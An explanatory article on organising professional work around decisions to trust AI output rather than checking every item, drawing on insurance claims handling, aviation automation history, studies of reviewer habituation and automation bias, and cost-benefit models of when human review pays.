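# Redesigning professional work so that people decide when to trust AI instead of checking every output

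## What does it mean to judge whether to trust an AI instead of checking its work?

Many professionals now receive work that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has already drafted, sorted or carried out, such as a letter to a patient, a change to a program or a decision on an insurance claim. Under exhaustive checking, a person reviews every AI output before anyone uses it. The alternative is to work by trust decisions, in which a person decides whether to accept an output or a whole class of outputs unchecked, to examine it, or to take back the work. Ideas about how to organise such work come from older research on automation in aircraft, factories and power stations, and from newer studies of organisations that use generative AI, which produces text, images and code.

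After a storm cuts the power for most of a day, claims staff at an Australian home insurer may face thousands of claims for spoiled food. *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, a November 2025 company article from Allianz, describes how the German insurance group prepares these claims with seven AI agents, programs that each carry out one part of a longer task. One plans the work and another handles data security. Others establish whether the policy covers spoiled food, whether bad weather struck at the right place and time, whether anything suggests fraud, and how much to pay. The last agent writes a summary for a claims professional, who makes the payment decision. Allianz says that "by design, payout decisions are never automated." The process takes less than five minutes from the customer's filing to the human review.

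Under that rule, the officer spends her day reading summaries. Suppose, using invented figures, that 120 arrive each morning and that checking each one against the policy and the customer's photographs takes four minutes. Reading them all would take eight hours. Nearly all are genuine claims for two or three hundred dollars' worth of groceries. The officer no longer looks up weather records, but she still reads everything, and a routine $90 claim waits in the same queue as one with a doubtful address.

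Now suppose she decides when to trust the software instead of checking every claim. She and her manager have agreed that the insurer pays any claim under $500 without further review if the outage record matches the address and the fraud check found nothing. The rule covers ninety of the 120 claims. The other thirty come to her because the amount is high, the records conflict, or the software recommends refusal, and she spends ten minutes on each. She uses some of the remaining time to audit a random sample of ten of the ninety paid claims, reading each closely. Three of the ten come from a suburb where the power never failed, so she suspends the rule for that area and reviews its claims herself. She gives most of her attention to how often each kind of claim goes wrong and whether last month's error rate still holds this week.

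Parts of the insurance business already run this way. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, from March 2026, reports that 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims were processed fully automatically in 2025. Software reads the invoice, compares fields such as the date and policy number with the policy data, and sends uncertain cases to a human expert. The article reports that simple claims are paid within a few hours, but it gives no error rate for the automated claims, which is the figure people would most want before deciding whether to trust the software.

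### The terms

Writers on this subject use several terms loosely, which causes confusion. *Human in the loop* means that a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect, as in the food-spoilage system described in the 2025 article. *Human on the loop* means that the AI proceeds by itself while a person watches overall performance and steps in on exceptions, which is closer to how the German pet claims work. Allianz uses "human-in-the-loop" for people who monitor AI and can intervene, so the phrase in a company's principles doesn't necessarily mean that anyone approves each decision.

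A person can approve AI output without checking it. An officer who clicks "approve" on 120 summaries without opening them is in the loop, because no money moves until she clicks, but she has checked none of them. In effect, she has decided to trust all 120 at once, without evidence and without a record of that decision.

*Supervisory control* means overseeing an automated process instead of carrying it out by hand. It includes planning what the machine should do, giving it instructions, monitoring it, diagnosing faults, intervening, and learning from what happened. A supervisor may be "in the loop", where the machine needs their approval before it acts, or "on the loop", where the machine acts on its own while they monitor it and can intervene.

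*Delegation* means giving an AI system a task, with stated limits, to complete without step-by-step approval. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, recommends it for tasks that are well understood and self-contained, and assumes that the person delegating is an expert who could judge the result. Delegation frees that person for harder work but reduces oversight. Someone who no longer sees how an output was produced may start accepting whatever the system produces, so Weiss recommends reviewing at least a sample of the outputs. The argument is conceptual. Weiss treats the tension between freeing the expert and keeping oversight as permanent, something people manage by handing over control and periodically taking it back.

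*Escalation* is the passing of a case from the AI to a person because a stated condition holds. The condition need not be doubt. In the German pet business the trigger is the software's uncertainty, whereas in the Australian food claims, Allianz reports, potential rejections go to experienced handlers. A refusal can therefore go to a person however sure the software is, presumably because a wrong refusal hurts the customer more than a wrong payment hurts the insurer. (The 2026 article leaves open whether a person still confirms every approval, as the company said in 2025.)

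*Over-reliance* is accepting wrong AI outputs, and *under-reliance* is rejecting or discounting right ones. The same person can do both. A claims officer might pay a bogus claim that the AI approved, then waste an hour reinvestigating a sound one. If she becomes more suspicious of everything, she will catch more bogus claims but also reinvestigate more sound ones. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong, which requires her to tell the cases apart. Checking every output does not guarantee appropriate reliance, since a person can read a wrong summary carefully and still agree with it.

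### One output, a class of cases, a whole system

People can decide to trust a single AI output, an AI's work on a class of cases, or an entire system and its supplier. These decisions require different evidence, and often different people should make them.

A person checking a single output can find the evidence in the claim file, which holds the receipt, the policy and the outage record. The skill they need is the ordinary skill of handling claims. Someone who has seen a thousand receipts notices when one looks wrong.

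When the officer trusts the AI with a class of cases, such as food claims under $500 with a matching outage, nobody looks at the individual receipts before payment, so she has to rely on how earlier claims of that kind turned out. She needs to define the class sensibly, interpret an error rate, and notice when new claims no longer resemble the ones used to calculate it. She also has to accept that some payments will be wrong. Expertise in reading receipts helps less than one might expect. Ten sound claims in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, because if one claim in ten were bad, such a run would still occur about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

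The record usually comes from people who checked earlier work. An insurer that has never examined its food claims has no basis for approving them without review. Weiss's advice on delegation also puts checking first. The expert works through the task with the AI prompt by prompt, compares its responses with their own judgment, and hands the task over only once they understand it well.

Deciding whether to trust a whole system means deciding whether to use it, for what tasks, and from which supplier. The relevant evidence includes tests before launch, how the supplier handles data and updates, and results across every class of case. Allianz registers each AI use early, assesses its risks at every stage until the system is retired, and gives managers dashboards that compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes. It also rules out some uses, such as emotion recognition to assess employees, even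 where the technology would work. Such exclusions do not depend on accuracy, and skill at reading claims does not prepare someone to decide on them.

Judging a class of outputs or a whole system saves more labour than judging each output, but makes each mistake bigger. Misjudging one output affects one claim, while misjudging a class causes errors until somebody notices, and a misjudged system can fail in places where nobody thought to look. Evidence from one level is also a poor guide to another. A system that its supplier reports as 95% accurate overall can still do very badly on one type of claim, and an officer's good experience with fridge claims is weak evidence about roof claims.

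### Where the idea comes from

Engineers worked on a version of this problem long before generative AI. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, including arrangements in which a person supervises a partly autonomous machine. It also introduced a widely used scale of ten levels of automation, from fully manual work to full automation.

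Five years later, nine specialists met for two days in Florida to discuss how to study such supervisors. The resulting report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), defined supervisory control in a strict sense and a looser one. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, monitors it, adjusts it now and then and receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop itself by sensing the surroundings and acting on them without waiting for the person. In the looser sense, the computer turns a person's general commands into detailed actions, or digests complex data for display. In both, the computer stands between the person and the process, and the report likens it to a knowledgeable member of staff. The workshop listed trust among the central concepts of the field. It also warned that supervision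 takes the controls out of the operator's hands but still depends on human decisions, and fails when those are bad.

The report placed all this in a "third wave" of human-machine research. The first wave studied displays and controls, and the second studied the behaviour of person and machine as a single loop. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the years from 1940 to 1985 similarly, ending with computers that help operators to decide and then carry out the decisions.

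Aviation has a distinction much like the one between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Under *management by consent*, the automation pursues goals the pilot has set but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase. The Airbus A320, for instance, will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot acts. Under *management by exception*, the automation does everything the flight requires unless the pilot objects. These arrangements raised similar worries, as cockpit researchers feared that pilots would come to give consent without much thought, and that those who managed only by exception would lose track of the flight.

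Pilots were deciding in which kinds of situations to trust automation well before this had a name. Early autopilots that followed radio beacons flew roughly as the aircraft passed over a beacon, so pilots who used them at all tended to switch to a simpler heading mode nearby. This was appropriate reliance, learned from experience of where the autopilot did badly. Over-reliance is just as old. In 1973, a Delta Air Lines DC-9 struck a sea wall short of the runway at Boston in very poor visibility. Its crew appear to have followed steering cues from an instrument set to the wrong mode, without adequately checking them against the raw landing signals.

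### The MIT study of generative AI at work

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a report from a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examines evidence on whether office and professional work is really becoming like work in the cockpit. Between 2023 and 2025, the group conducted dozens of interviews with people responsible for AI at more than 20 companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. It also held a series of meetings with representatives of more than 50 companies and other organisations, and compared what managers told it with surveys of workers and the public. Google's Digital Future Initiative and the Siegel Family Endowment funded the work.

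The main finding is that, where companies deployed generative AI, people's tasks moved from execution towards supervision. At the hospital network Mass General Brigham, a tool drafts replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit. Lawyers review clauses that software has pulled from a mass of documents. An insurer of valuable assets, which the report calls Epsilon, wanted its field staff to review information the AI had assembled instead of searching through manuals. Armstrong and Shah compare the change with that experienced by machinists, who once operated mills by hand and now oversee computer-controlled ones. They also compare it with the work of airline pilots and utility control room operators.

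Supervisory jobs in nuclear power and aerospace are interesting and well paid, if intense. People who monitor automated equipment in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. Moving to supervision therefore doesn't guarantee a better job, so the report adds advice on interfaces, training and accountability.

One of its ten lessons is "Learn when to trust". The reasoning is that users of generative AI cannot easily calibrate their trust in a system whose workings they cannot see, so if the technology stays opaque, organisations have to establish practices that let workers find out when they can rely on it. It is sensible to put this burden on organisations, because a claims officer with no access to past error rates will not acquire good judgment just by being told to be careful.

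Armstrong and Shah also distinguish three ways automation can go wrong: disuse, where an organisation fails to automate something that would have benefited; misuse, where it deploys the technology with poor results; and overuse, where the technology works well but has unintended consequences. Overuse differs from over-reliance, because a team might accept only correct outputs and still find two years later that its junior staff never learned the work.

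The study shows less about trust decisions than its vocabulary suggests. About half of the early applications it lists produce drafts, such as medical notes, sections of drug applications and proposals to investment clients. Many of the others answer questions from employees such as insurance field staff, shop assistants and factory technicians. Reviewing a draft is supervision in the ordinary sense, but it fits the strict 1984 definition poorly because nothing happens until the person acts. Where people review every draft, they are checking every output. Some companies went further and designed software to answer routine staff or customer questions by itself and send the harder ones to people. The clearest trust decisions in the report concern whole systems. At Lambda, a pseudonym for a large insurer, staff proposed more than 300 uses of generative AI in 2023. A committee reviewed proposals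 for financial impact and for fit with regulation and company principles, and about thirty went live. The advice about learning when to trust AI draws on the interviews and on earlier research into automation. The study did not measure whether workers who followed this advice did better.

The sample further limits how widely the findings apply. The firms were mainly large and established, many of them in old industries that change slowly, and the interviewees were often managers rather than the people whose tasks had changed. Some of the applications were still only plans when the interviews began. AI agents came up only near the end of the research, and Armstrong and Shah judged them an incremental step beyond robotic process automation, the older office software that repeats a fixed series of clicks. They add that supervising agents is more demanding, because an agent can choose among several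 routes to a goal. The report's discussion of agents has become outdated the fastest. A habit of reviewing drafts doesn't help with an agent that prices an insurance policy and sends the quote without producing a draft for anyone to review.

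## Why does checking every output break down?

An insurer that worries about its claims software can have someone read every summary before it pays a claim. This probably works in the first week, when the claims officer is curious about the software, expects mistakes and finds some. Six months later she still opens every file, but she may well be catching a smaller share of the errors. She pays less attention because errors are rare, and approving has become a habit. The AI's draft influences how she reads the file, and she can't tell when she has checked enough. These are separate problems, so fixing one may not fix the others.

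### Rare errors

The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed in 1948 that people who watched a pointer move round a dial, looking for occasional double jumps, missed more of them after the first half hour. This vigilance decline happens even when people are trying their best.

Checking also becomes harder when errors are rare. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, compares checking AI output to screening luggage at airports. Inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they easily conclude that there is nothing in the bag. She adds that people can see progress when they write a page but may learn only that nothing was wrong when they check one. Checking feels like wasted effort after many days without finding an error.

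So a better AI system can make the person checking it worse at catching errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software gets 100 claims in every 1,000 wrong and the officer catches 80 of them. A new version gets only 10 wrong, but she catches just 4 because she now hardly ever sees a mistake. Customers are better off, because 6 errors get through instead of 20. But the officer spends as many hours reading as before to find 4 errors instead of 80. Her manager still relies on her checks, remembering that she used to catch four errors in five, when she now catches only two in five.

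### Approval as a habit

A reviewer who approves nearly every file may get into the habit of approving without reading. This is different from tiredness, since a tired reviewer is still looking. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey of research on how such partnerships fail, calls the strain of continuously validating AI output *verification fatigue*. It also describes *alert fatigue*, in which people who see too many prompts and warnings begin to ignore the important ones. Developers who use coding agents know this from the many permission prompts they see.

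The most detailed field evidence comes from software, where programmers propose changes to a shared program by submitting *pull requests* for others to review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of pull requests that AI agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. They split each person's reviews into an early half and a late half.

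Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early half of reviewers' experience to 36.8% in the late half. Between the first tenth and the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote less. The average number of comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and the average number of words fell from 18.6 to 13.5. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and didn't change for the rest.

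The shift also varied by agent:

| Agent | Reviewers | Early approval rate | Change, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| OpenAI Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Yu and colleagues describe a clear rise for both Copilot and Devin, but only Copilot's interval excludes zero. The data for the other three agents, including Devin, are compatible with no change. Yu and colleagues rightly warn against attributing the differences to the agents themselves, since Copilot had far more reviewers.

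Approval may have gone up because reviewers learned, correctly, that the agents deserved it, or because they had too much to review and let things through. Yu and colleagues favour a third explanation, habituation, in which reviewers stopped inspecting closely after a run of good experiences. Their main evidence is that reviewers wrote less in their comments, and that those whose approval rates rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most (a correlation of −0.556). They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would have approved more but inspected as thoroughly as before.

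This inference is weak. Comments on code usually point out problems, so if the agents made fewer mistakes, an equally careful reviewer would write fewer comments. The correlation has the same flaw. Reviewers generally have fewer complaints about changes they approve than about changes they send back, so approvals and comments would move in opposite directions whatever the cause. Reviewers should also spend less effort checking agents they have good reason to trust, since that is the point of learning which agents to trust.

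The other checks don't separate a change in reviewers from an improvement in the agents. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which rules out reviewers having become more lenient about everything. But better agents would also raise approval for agent-written pull requests alone. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a change in the reviewers rather than in any single agent's code, but they also note that all four agents received updates during 2025, so all of them may have improved together. The typical pull request stayed the same size, but size is weak evidence of quality.

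Yu and colleagues tested whether approval rose because the agents improved or because the reviewers changed. Agents improve over time, while habits grow with the number of reviews, so they estimated the effects of date and experience separately for each reviewer. More experience was associated with more approval for 65% of reviewers, and a later date for only 46%. This is some evidence that the reviewers themselves changed. But a person's review count always rises with time, and half of these reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for separating the two effects. Experience can also raise approval by teaching reviewers something true, not just by forming a habit.

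The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That figure includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it can't show whether reviewers read more or less carefully. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, people approved only 42.4% of the time. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict, so people don't appear to have been rubber-stamping.

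To tell whether reviewers were right to write less, someone would have to track the approved changes and see whether the number that later needed repair held steady. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality over time. Coding agents improved quickly in 2025, so some of the extra approval was probably deserved, and habit may account for some of the rest. Either way, an approval late in the period did not represent the same review as one at the start, and a team that treats all approvals as equal amounts of checking will miss the difference.

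Some people skip the check on purpose. In six experiments with 1,370 participants, Le and Kunz studied what they call AI complacency, in which employees knowingly neglect to validate AI output even when it contains systematic errors. They trace it to weak accountability for monitoring. Skipping the check seems to be common. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure includes sensible decisions as well as reckless ones, since accepting an AI's suggested meeting title unread is harmless.

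### Reading a draft that sounds right

A draft influences even a person who reads every word of it. An officer who works out a claim from the receipts asks how much the food was worth. If the officer instead starts from a draft that says "$180 of spoiled food, consistent with receipts", the question becomes whether anything is wrong with $180, which is easier to answer with "no". The draft is an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little.

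This is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated aid's suggestions instead of looking for evidence oneself. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people using a mostly reliable computer aid in a simulated flight task missed events it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments contradicted it.

*AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a similar finding with current AI. Researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute had 416 people judge an AI's answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions, either alone or with an AI assistant. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 62.5% alone and 61.7% or 64.5% with help, depending on the assistant. But when the AI was wrong, people working alone caught 36.7% of the errors and people with help caught 20.6%. Help improved accuracy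 on the other cases, so the loss didn't show in the average. An organisation that hopes to relieve its checkers by giving them an AI assistant should look at the two kinds of case separately.

People working alone had no assistant to mislead them, and checking was their whole task, yet they still missed nearly two errors in three. The share of errors people catch depends heavily on how hard the errors are, so the rate may be different for insurance claims. But the result is a reason not to assume that a human check catches most errors.

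Fluent writing makes checking harder. Feigh cites research showing that people find material more credible when it is easy to read, and generative AI writes its bad answers as smoothly as its good ones. A nervous junior colleague hedges or leaves a gap where he is unsure, and an experienced manager knows to look there. Feigh also points to an analysis of 86 studies which found that people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. A doctor who wrote a discharge letter herself is therefore better placed to notice that it omits a drug than one who only reads it, because the remaining text can read well without the missing drug.

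All this assumes that the reader can recognise a good answer. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes people who don't know what a sound legal clause or piece of code looks like. Reading every output carefully doesn't protect them, because they can't judge what they read and may not recognise when something has gone wrong.

### No place to stop

Someone checking a report doesn't know when the job is finished, or even good enough, whereas the writer generally does. According to Feigh, checkers must decide what to examine and how, without knowing whether an error exists, where it might be or what form it might take.

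The search for errors has no natural end. Suppose one report in ten contains a serious error, and a careful reading finds such an error half the time. If the first reading finds nothing, the chance that the report is still wrong falls from 10% to about 5%. A second clean reading brings it to just under 3%, and a third to a little over 1%. The chance never reaches zero, and each reading takes as much work as the one before but removes less doubt. These figures are also optimistic, because someone who missed an error once will often miss it again for the same reason. So people stop when they run out of time or when the report feels right, which happens sooner when the report is fluent.

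Finding an error doesn't end the work either. The checker has to correct it and then check the correction, which may have broken something else. Feigh cites research in which the more work a mistake took to fix, the less likely people were to fix it, even though they had already found it.

Checking is hardest when an output is long and its parts depend on each other. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which deals with scientific research, describes how even experienced researchers can lose track of which statements came from evidence and which began as the AI's suggestions. An instruction to "check everything" also means much more work for a doctoral student, who needs substantial background reading to identify a weakness that a specialist may recognise at a glance.

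### How much time checking takes

Feigh calls this combined load the *verification burden*, which she defines as the mental effort of trying to regain authority over work that one has partly delegated but is still responsible for. The idea goes back to the cognitive engineer David Woods, who in 1985 described a double bind in which automation has the authority in practice but a human keeps the responsibility. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) uses the phrase more broadly for all the work of managing verification, including the time and coordination it takes.

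A software practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said, "I have to work harder, I feel like, with AI." The practitioner could produce more, felt obliged to, and, being accountable for the results, read them line by line. This complicates Le and Kunz's finding. Stronger accountability may well make people check, but on this evidence the checking makes their work harder, and an employer who adds accountability without adding time is asking for both more output and more reading.

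*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known figure for how many hours this takes. Its survey, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026, covered 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who did most of their work on a computer. They reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week on *botsitting*, the report's term for the labour of making AI usable.

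But botsitting includes much more than checking. Workers spent 2.3 of those hours giving the AI context it lacked, such as which version of a file was final. They spent 2.2 hours supervising outputs, 1.7 debugging, and the small remainder on tasks such as clean-up and moving between tools. Checking therefore took 2.2 hours, or 3.9 with debugging included.

The survey has other limits. Workers estimated their own hours, and the sample leans towards senior staff, technology companies and keen users of AI. The publisher, Glean, also sells a remedy for the largest item on the list, software that supplies AI systems with a company's context. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* compares the 6.4 hours with the 11 hours a week that workers say AI saves them, and concludes that more than half of the saving is offset by other work. But workers may already have subtracted the time they spend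 fixing AI's mistakes when they estimated the saving, in which case the comparison subtracts it twice.

Hinds and colleagues also report that 69% of AI users admit to "botshitting", which roughly means passing on AI work they haven't verified or can't defend. The measure counts anyone who admits to at least one of several behaviours, including using unapproved software and blaming AI for their own mistakes. On a narrower item that is more useful here, 41% say they sometimes deliver AI work they couldn't explain if asked. Unchecked work seems to grow with the amount of AI work. Among the heaviest users, 82% admitted to at least one of the behaviours, compared with 50% of the lightest.

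Other surveys give quite different impressions. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* cites an estimate from the software company Sage of perhaps 15 or more hours a week spent verifying and correcting. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, a report for the polling firm Gallup, found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, and that most notice no change in mental effort. None of these numbers shows how much time checking AI takes in general, because they come from different people answering different questions, and hardly anyone has measured the hours directly.

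People also misjudge how long their work takes. Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed they had been faster. The trial used the tools of early 2025, so the 19% is out of date. The misjudgment is the more lasting finding, and it is a reason for caution about all the self-reported hours above, which could be too high or too low.

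The burden largely disappears where checking takes little effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI raises productivity most in structured work where people can easily see whether the result is good. In the studies it covers, productivity rose by 26% in software development and by 14% to 15% among customer support staff. A program can be run through automated tests in seconds, and a support agent can see at once whether a suggested reply answers the customer's question. Feigh herself says the evidence does not establish a universal verification "tax".

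The burden of checking can also shift to someone else, as when a worker passes on a draft without reading it. Volume adds to the problem. Murray writes for the MIT Sloan School of Management that AI can now produce work faster than people can verify it, and that code often ships anyway. Tate and Yang (2026), in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, worry about what happens if expert reviewers resign. Their junior replacements may be readier to trust AI content and approve it quickly. The queue would then move faster while the reviews got worse, and a manager who tracked only the queue would mistake this for an improvement.

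### When people should check everything

Checking every output can still make sense where work involves little volume or repetition, since these cause many of its failures. A barrister who files five AI-assisted documents a year won't slip into a habit of approving them. Five documents a year are also too few to establish a reliable error rate, so she has to judge each one on its contents.

The case for checking every output is stronger when the stakes are high. eDiscovery Today's *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2026) discusses the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj's argument that, however fast AI produces text, the bottleneck in serious legal work is the time, skill and ethical attention needed to verify it. This argument usually serves as a warning that lawyers will save little time. It is equally a reason to keep checking, because losing the time savings is less serious than filing an invented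 precedent, which may harm a client irreversibly. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even if an AI could verify its own outputs perfectly, high-stakes fields would still need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use.

New systems are the third case, because they have no record of earlier checks to rely on. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* argues that when people validate outputs, they create a record of right answers that can improve the AI's calibration, so that its stated confidence is closer to how often it is right.

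Building that record takes a limited amount of reading. Suppose the insurer checks its first 300 food claims in full and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so the insurer has fair grounds to believe the rate is lower. At four minutes a claim, the check takes twenty hours. The insurer may have to repeat it after a software update or when a new kind of storm damage appears.

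However, the record contains only the errors that readers noticed, and readers miss errors for all the reasons described above. If they catch half, the insurer will believe that its software makes half as many errors as it really does, and so will stop checking.

Having two people check the same work separately makes it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose two officers each read the same 500 claims, and one finds twelve errors, the other ten, with six on both lists. The second officer found half of the first one's twelve, so she probably finds about half of all errors, which puts the total near twenty. Together they found sixteen, so about four remain. The true number will be higher if some errors are hard for everyone to spot, as errors in well-written summaries tend to be. The officers also have to record what they examined and what they changed, because a record of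 approvals alone isn't enough to calculate an error rate.

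## When is an output worth checking?

Whether checking an AI system's output is worth the money depends on how often the system makes mistakes, how often a reviewer notices them, how much a missed mistake costs the company, and how much the review costs.

Take an imaginary company whose AI drafts 1,000 letters to customers a day. Let *p* be the chance that a letter is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking saves money only if the letter is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability p × d, and the saving is then L. So a letter is worth checking when

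p × d × L > c

Suppose 2% of the letters are wrong, reviewers catch 70% of errors, a wrong letter costs $300 and a check costs $4. Checking one letter then prevents $4.20 in losses on average (0.02 × 0.7 × $300). Checking all 1,000 costs $4,000 and prevents $4,200 in losses, so the company gains $200 a day.

That margin is thin. Checking breaks even at an error rate of c / (d × L), or about 1.9%. If reviewers caught 60% of errors instead of 70%, checking everything would lose money, and catch rates tend to fall when errors are rare. A company that is unsure of L can calculate the minimum L that would justify checking everything. In this example, a wrong letter would have to cost more than about $286.

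Weather forecasters have long used a version of this rule, the *cost-loss model*, to decide when a forecast justifies precautions. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to AI answers and assumes that review always prevents the loss. Under that assumption, a 30% chance of a fault justifies a review that costs 20% of the loss, but not one that costs 40%.

Reviewers can also turn good letters into bad ones. If a reviewer spoils a correct letter with probability *f*, at a loss of *H*, the letter is worth checking only when

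p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × H

Suppose reviewers spoil one good letter in a hundred, and each spoiled letter also costs $300. With 980 good letters a day, that adds $2,940 to the daily cost of checking everything and turns the $200 gain into a $2,740 loss. Spoiling even one good letter in a thousand would eliminate the gain.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, combines the errors reviewers miss and the errors they introduce into one figure, the error rate after review. For the letters, review at the 1% spoiling rate would cut the error rate from 2% to about 1.6%. That improvement is worth $1.26 a letter, but the review costs $4. The paper also proves that no single confidence cut-off suits every field in a document, because fields differ in what an error costs and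 how well reviewers catch it.

### Telling risky letters from safe ones

The 2% error rate is an average, and some letters are riskier than others. Suppose 100 of the letters deal with complicated complaints and have an error rate of 11%, while the other 900 are routine and have an error rate of 1%. That still makes 20 wrong letters a day. Leaving aside any letters that reviewers spoil, the company's options look like this:

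| Letters checked | Cost of checking | Losses averted | Net gain | Wrong letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | $4,000 | $4,200 | $200 | 6 |
| The 100 risky ones | $400 | $2,310 | $1,910 | about 12 |
| The 900 routine ones | $3,600 | $1,890 | −$1,710 | about 14 |

Checking only the risky letters gains over nine times as much as checking them all. The extra gain comes entirely from skipping checks that cost $4 each and prevent an average of $2.10 in harm. But the company also sends out twice as many wrong letters as when it checked everything, so this is the right choice only if $300 fully covers the harm a wrong letter does.

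The gain depends on knowing which letters are risky. If the company picks its 100 letters with a risk score that is no better than chance, they contain two errors on average, and checking them costs $400 and averts $420 in losses. The 100 letters must contain at least three of the day's 20 errors for this to be better than checking everything. A score can also be worse than chance, for example if it rates fluent letters as safe and the software's worst letters are fluent. If the 100 letters contain only one error, the company loses $190 by checking them.

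The score doesn't have to be exact, though. As *Every pooling rule has its world* points out, a wrong probability costs money only when it leads to a different action. Rating a letter at 5% when its true risk is 11% does no harm, because both figures are above the break-even rate of 1.9%. Rating it at 1.5% would put it below that rate, so nobody would check it.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested several risk scores on a real prediction problem. Their model used weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River at The Dalles, in the north-western United States, would be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They set the cost of an expert review at 1 unit, a false alarm at 3 and a missed warm day at 100. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of a cool day is worth checking when its chance of being wrong exceeds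 1%, because a mistake would cost 100 units. For a prediction of a warm day, where a mistake would cost only 3, the threshold is 33%.

Over 1,208 test days, a fully automatic policy that took these costs into account cost 0.596 units a day. Two hand-made risk scores did worse, at 0.814 and 1.244. The more expensive one sent reviewers 93.2% of the model's errors, more than any other policy, but only by sending them three-quarters of all days. A manager who looked only at the share of errors reaching a reviewer would have picked that policy, even though it cost about twice as much as having no reviewers.

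The policy with the lowest cost relied on the model's own confidence. It sent 31% of days to review and cost 0.416 units a day. A score built from six kinds of signal was slightly better at ranking days by their chance of error, but using it cost 0.567 units a day. Missed errors were so costly that much depended on estimating risks close to 1%, and there were only 1,195 past cases to learn from. The study shows that a company should judge a risk score by the total cost of the decisions it leads to. It doesn't show that simple scores usually cost less, because it covers one river and its costs are illustrative.

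To improve accuracy, reviewers also have to be right more often than the AI on the particular cases they receive. On the river, that meant being right on more than about 93% of the days sent for review. A specialist who was right on 90% of them would have made the combined system less accurate.

### How long to keep looking

The break-even rule assumes that a check takes a fixed amount of time, but a reviewer can skim a letter or spend an hour on it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to reveal an error. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to sort out if it goes undetected. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of drafts are wrong (5 ÷ (600 − 10)). Above that rate, the reviewer should keep reading until the chance of an undetected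 error falls to 0.85%. This gives reviewers a stopping point they otherwise lack, provided they know the AI's error rate and their own speed.

A better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate. Whether 10% or 2% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who follows this rule lets through the same 0.85% but spends less time reading. Quality improves only when the AI's error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point nobody needs to check. Until then, the way to let fewer errors through is to make them easier to find, for instance by having the AI link each figure to its source. The exact result depends on assumptions about how people search. Lijo finds that it holds only approximately if reviewers stop at the first error they find.

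The model's assumptions also imply that trusting the AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. A reviewer who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is may save about 12 minutes a task, but the extra errors lead to a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who underestimates the AI's reliability by the same factor loses only about seven minutes.

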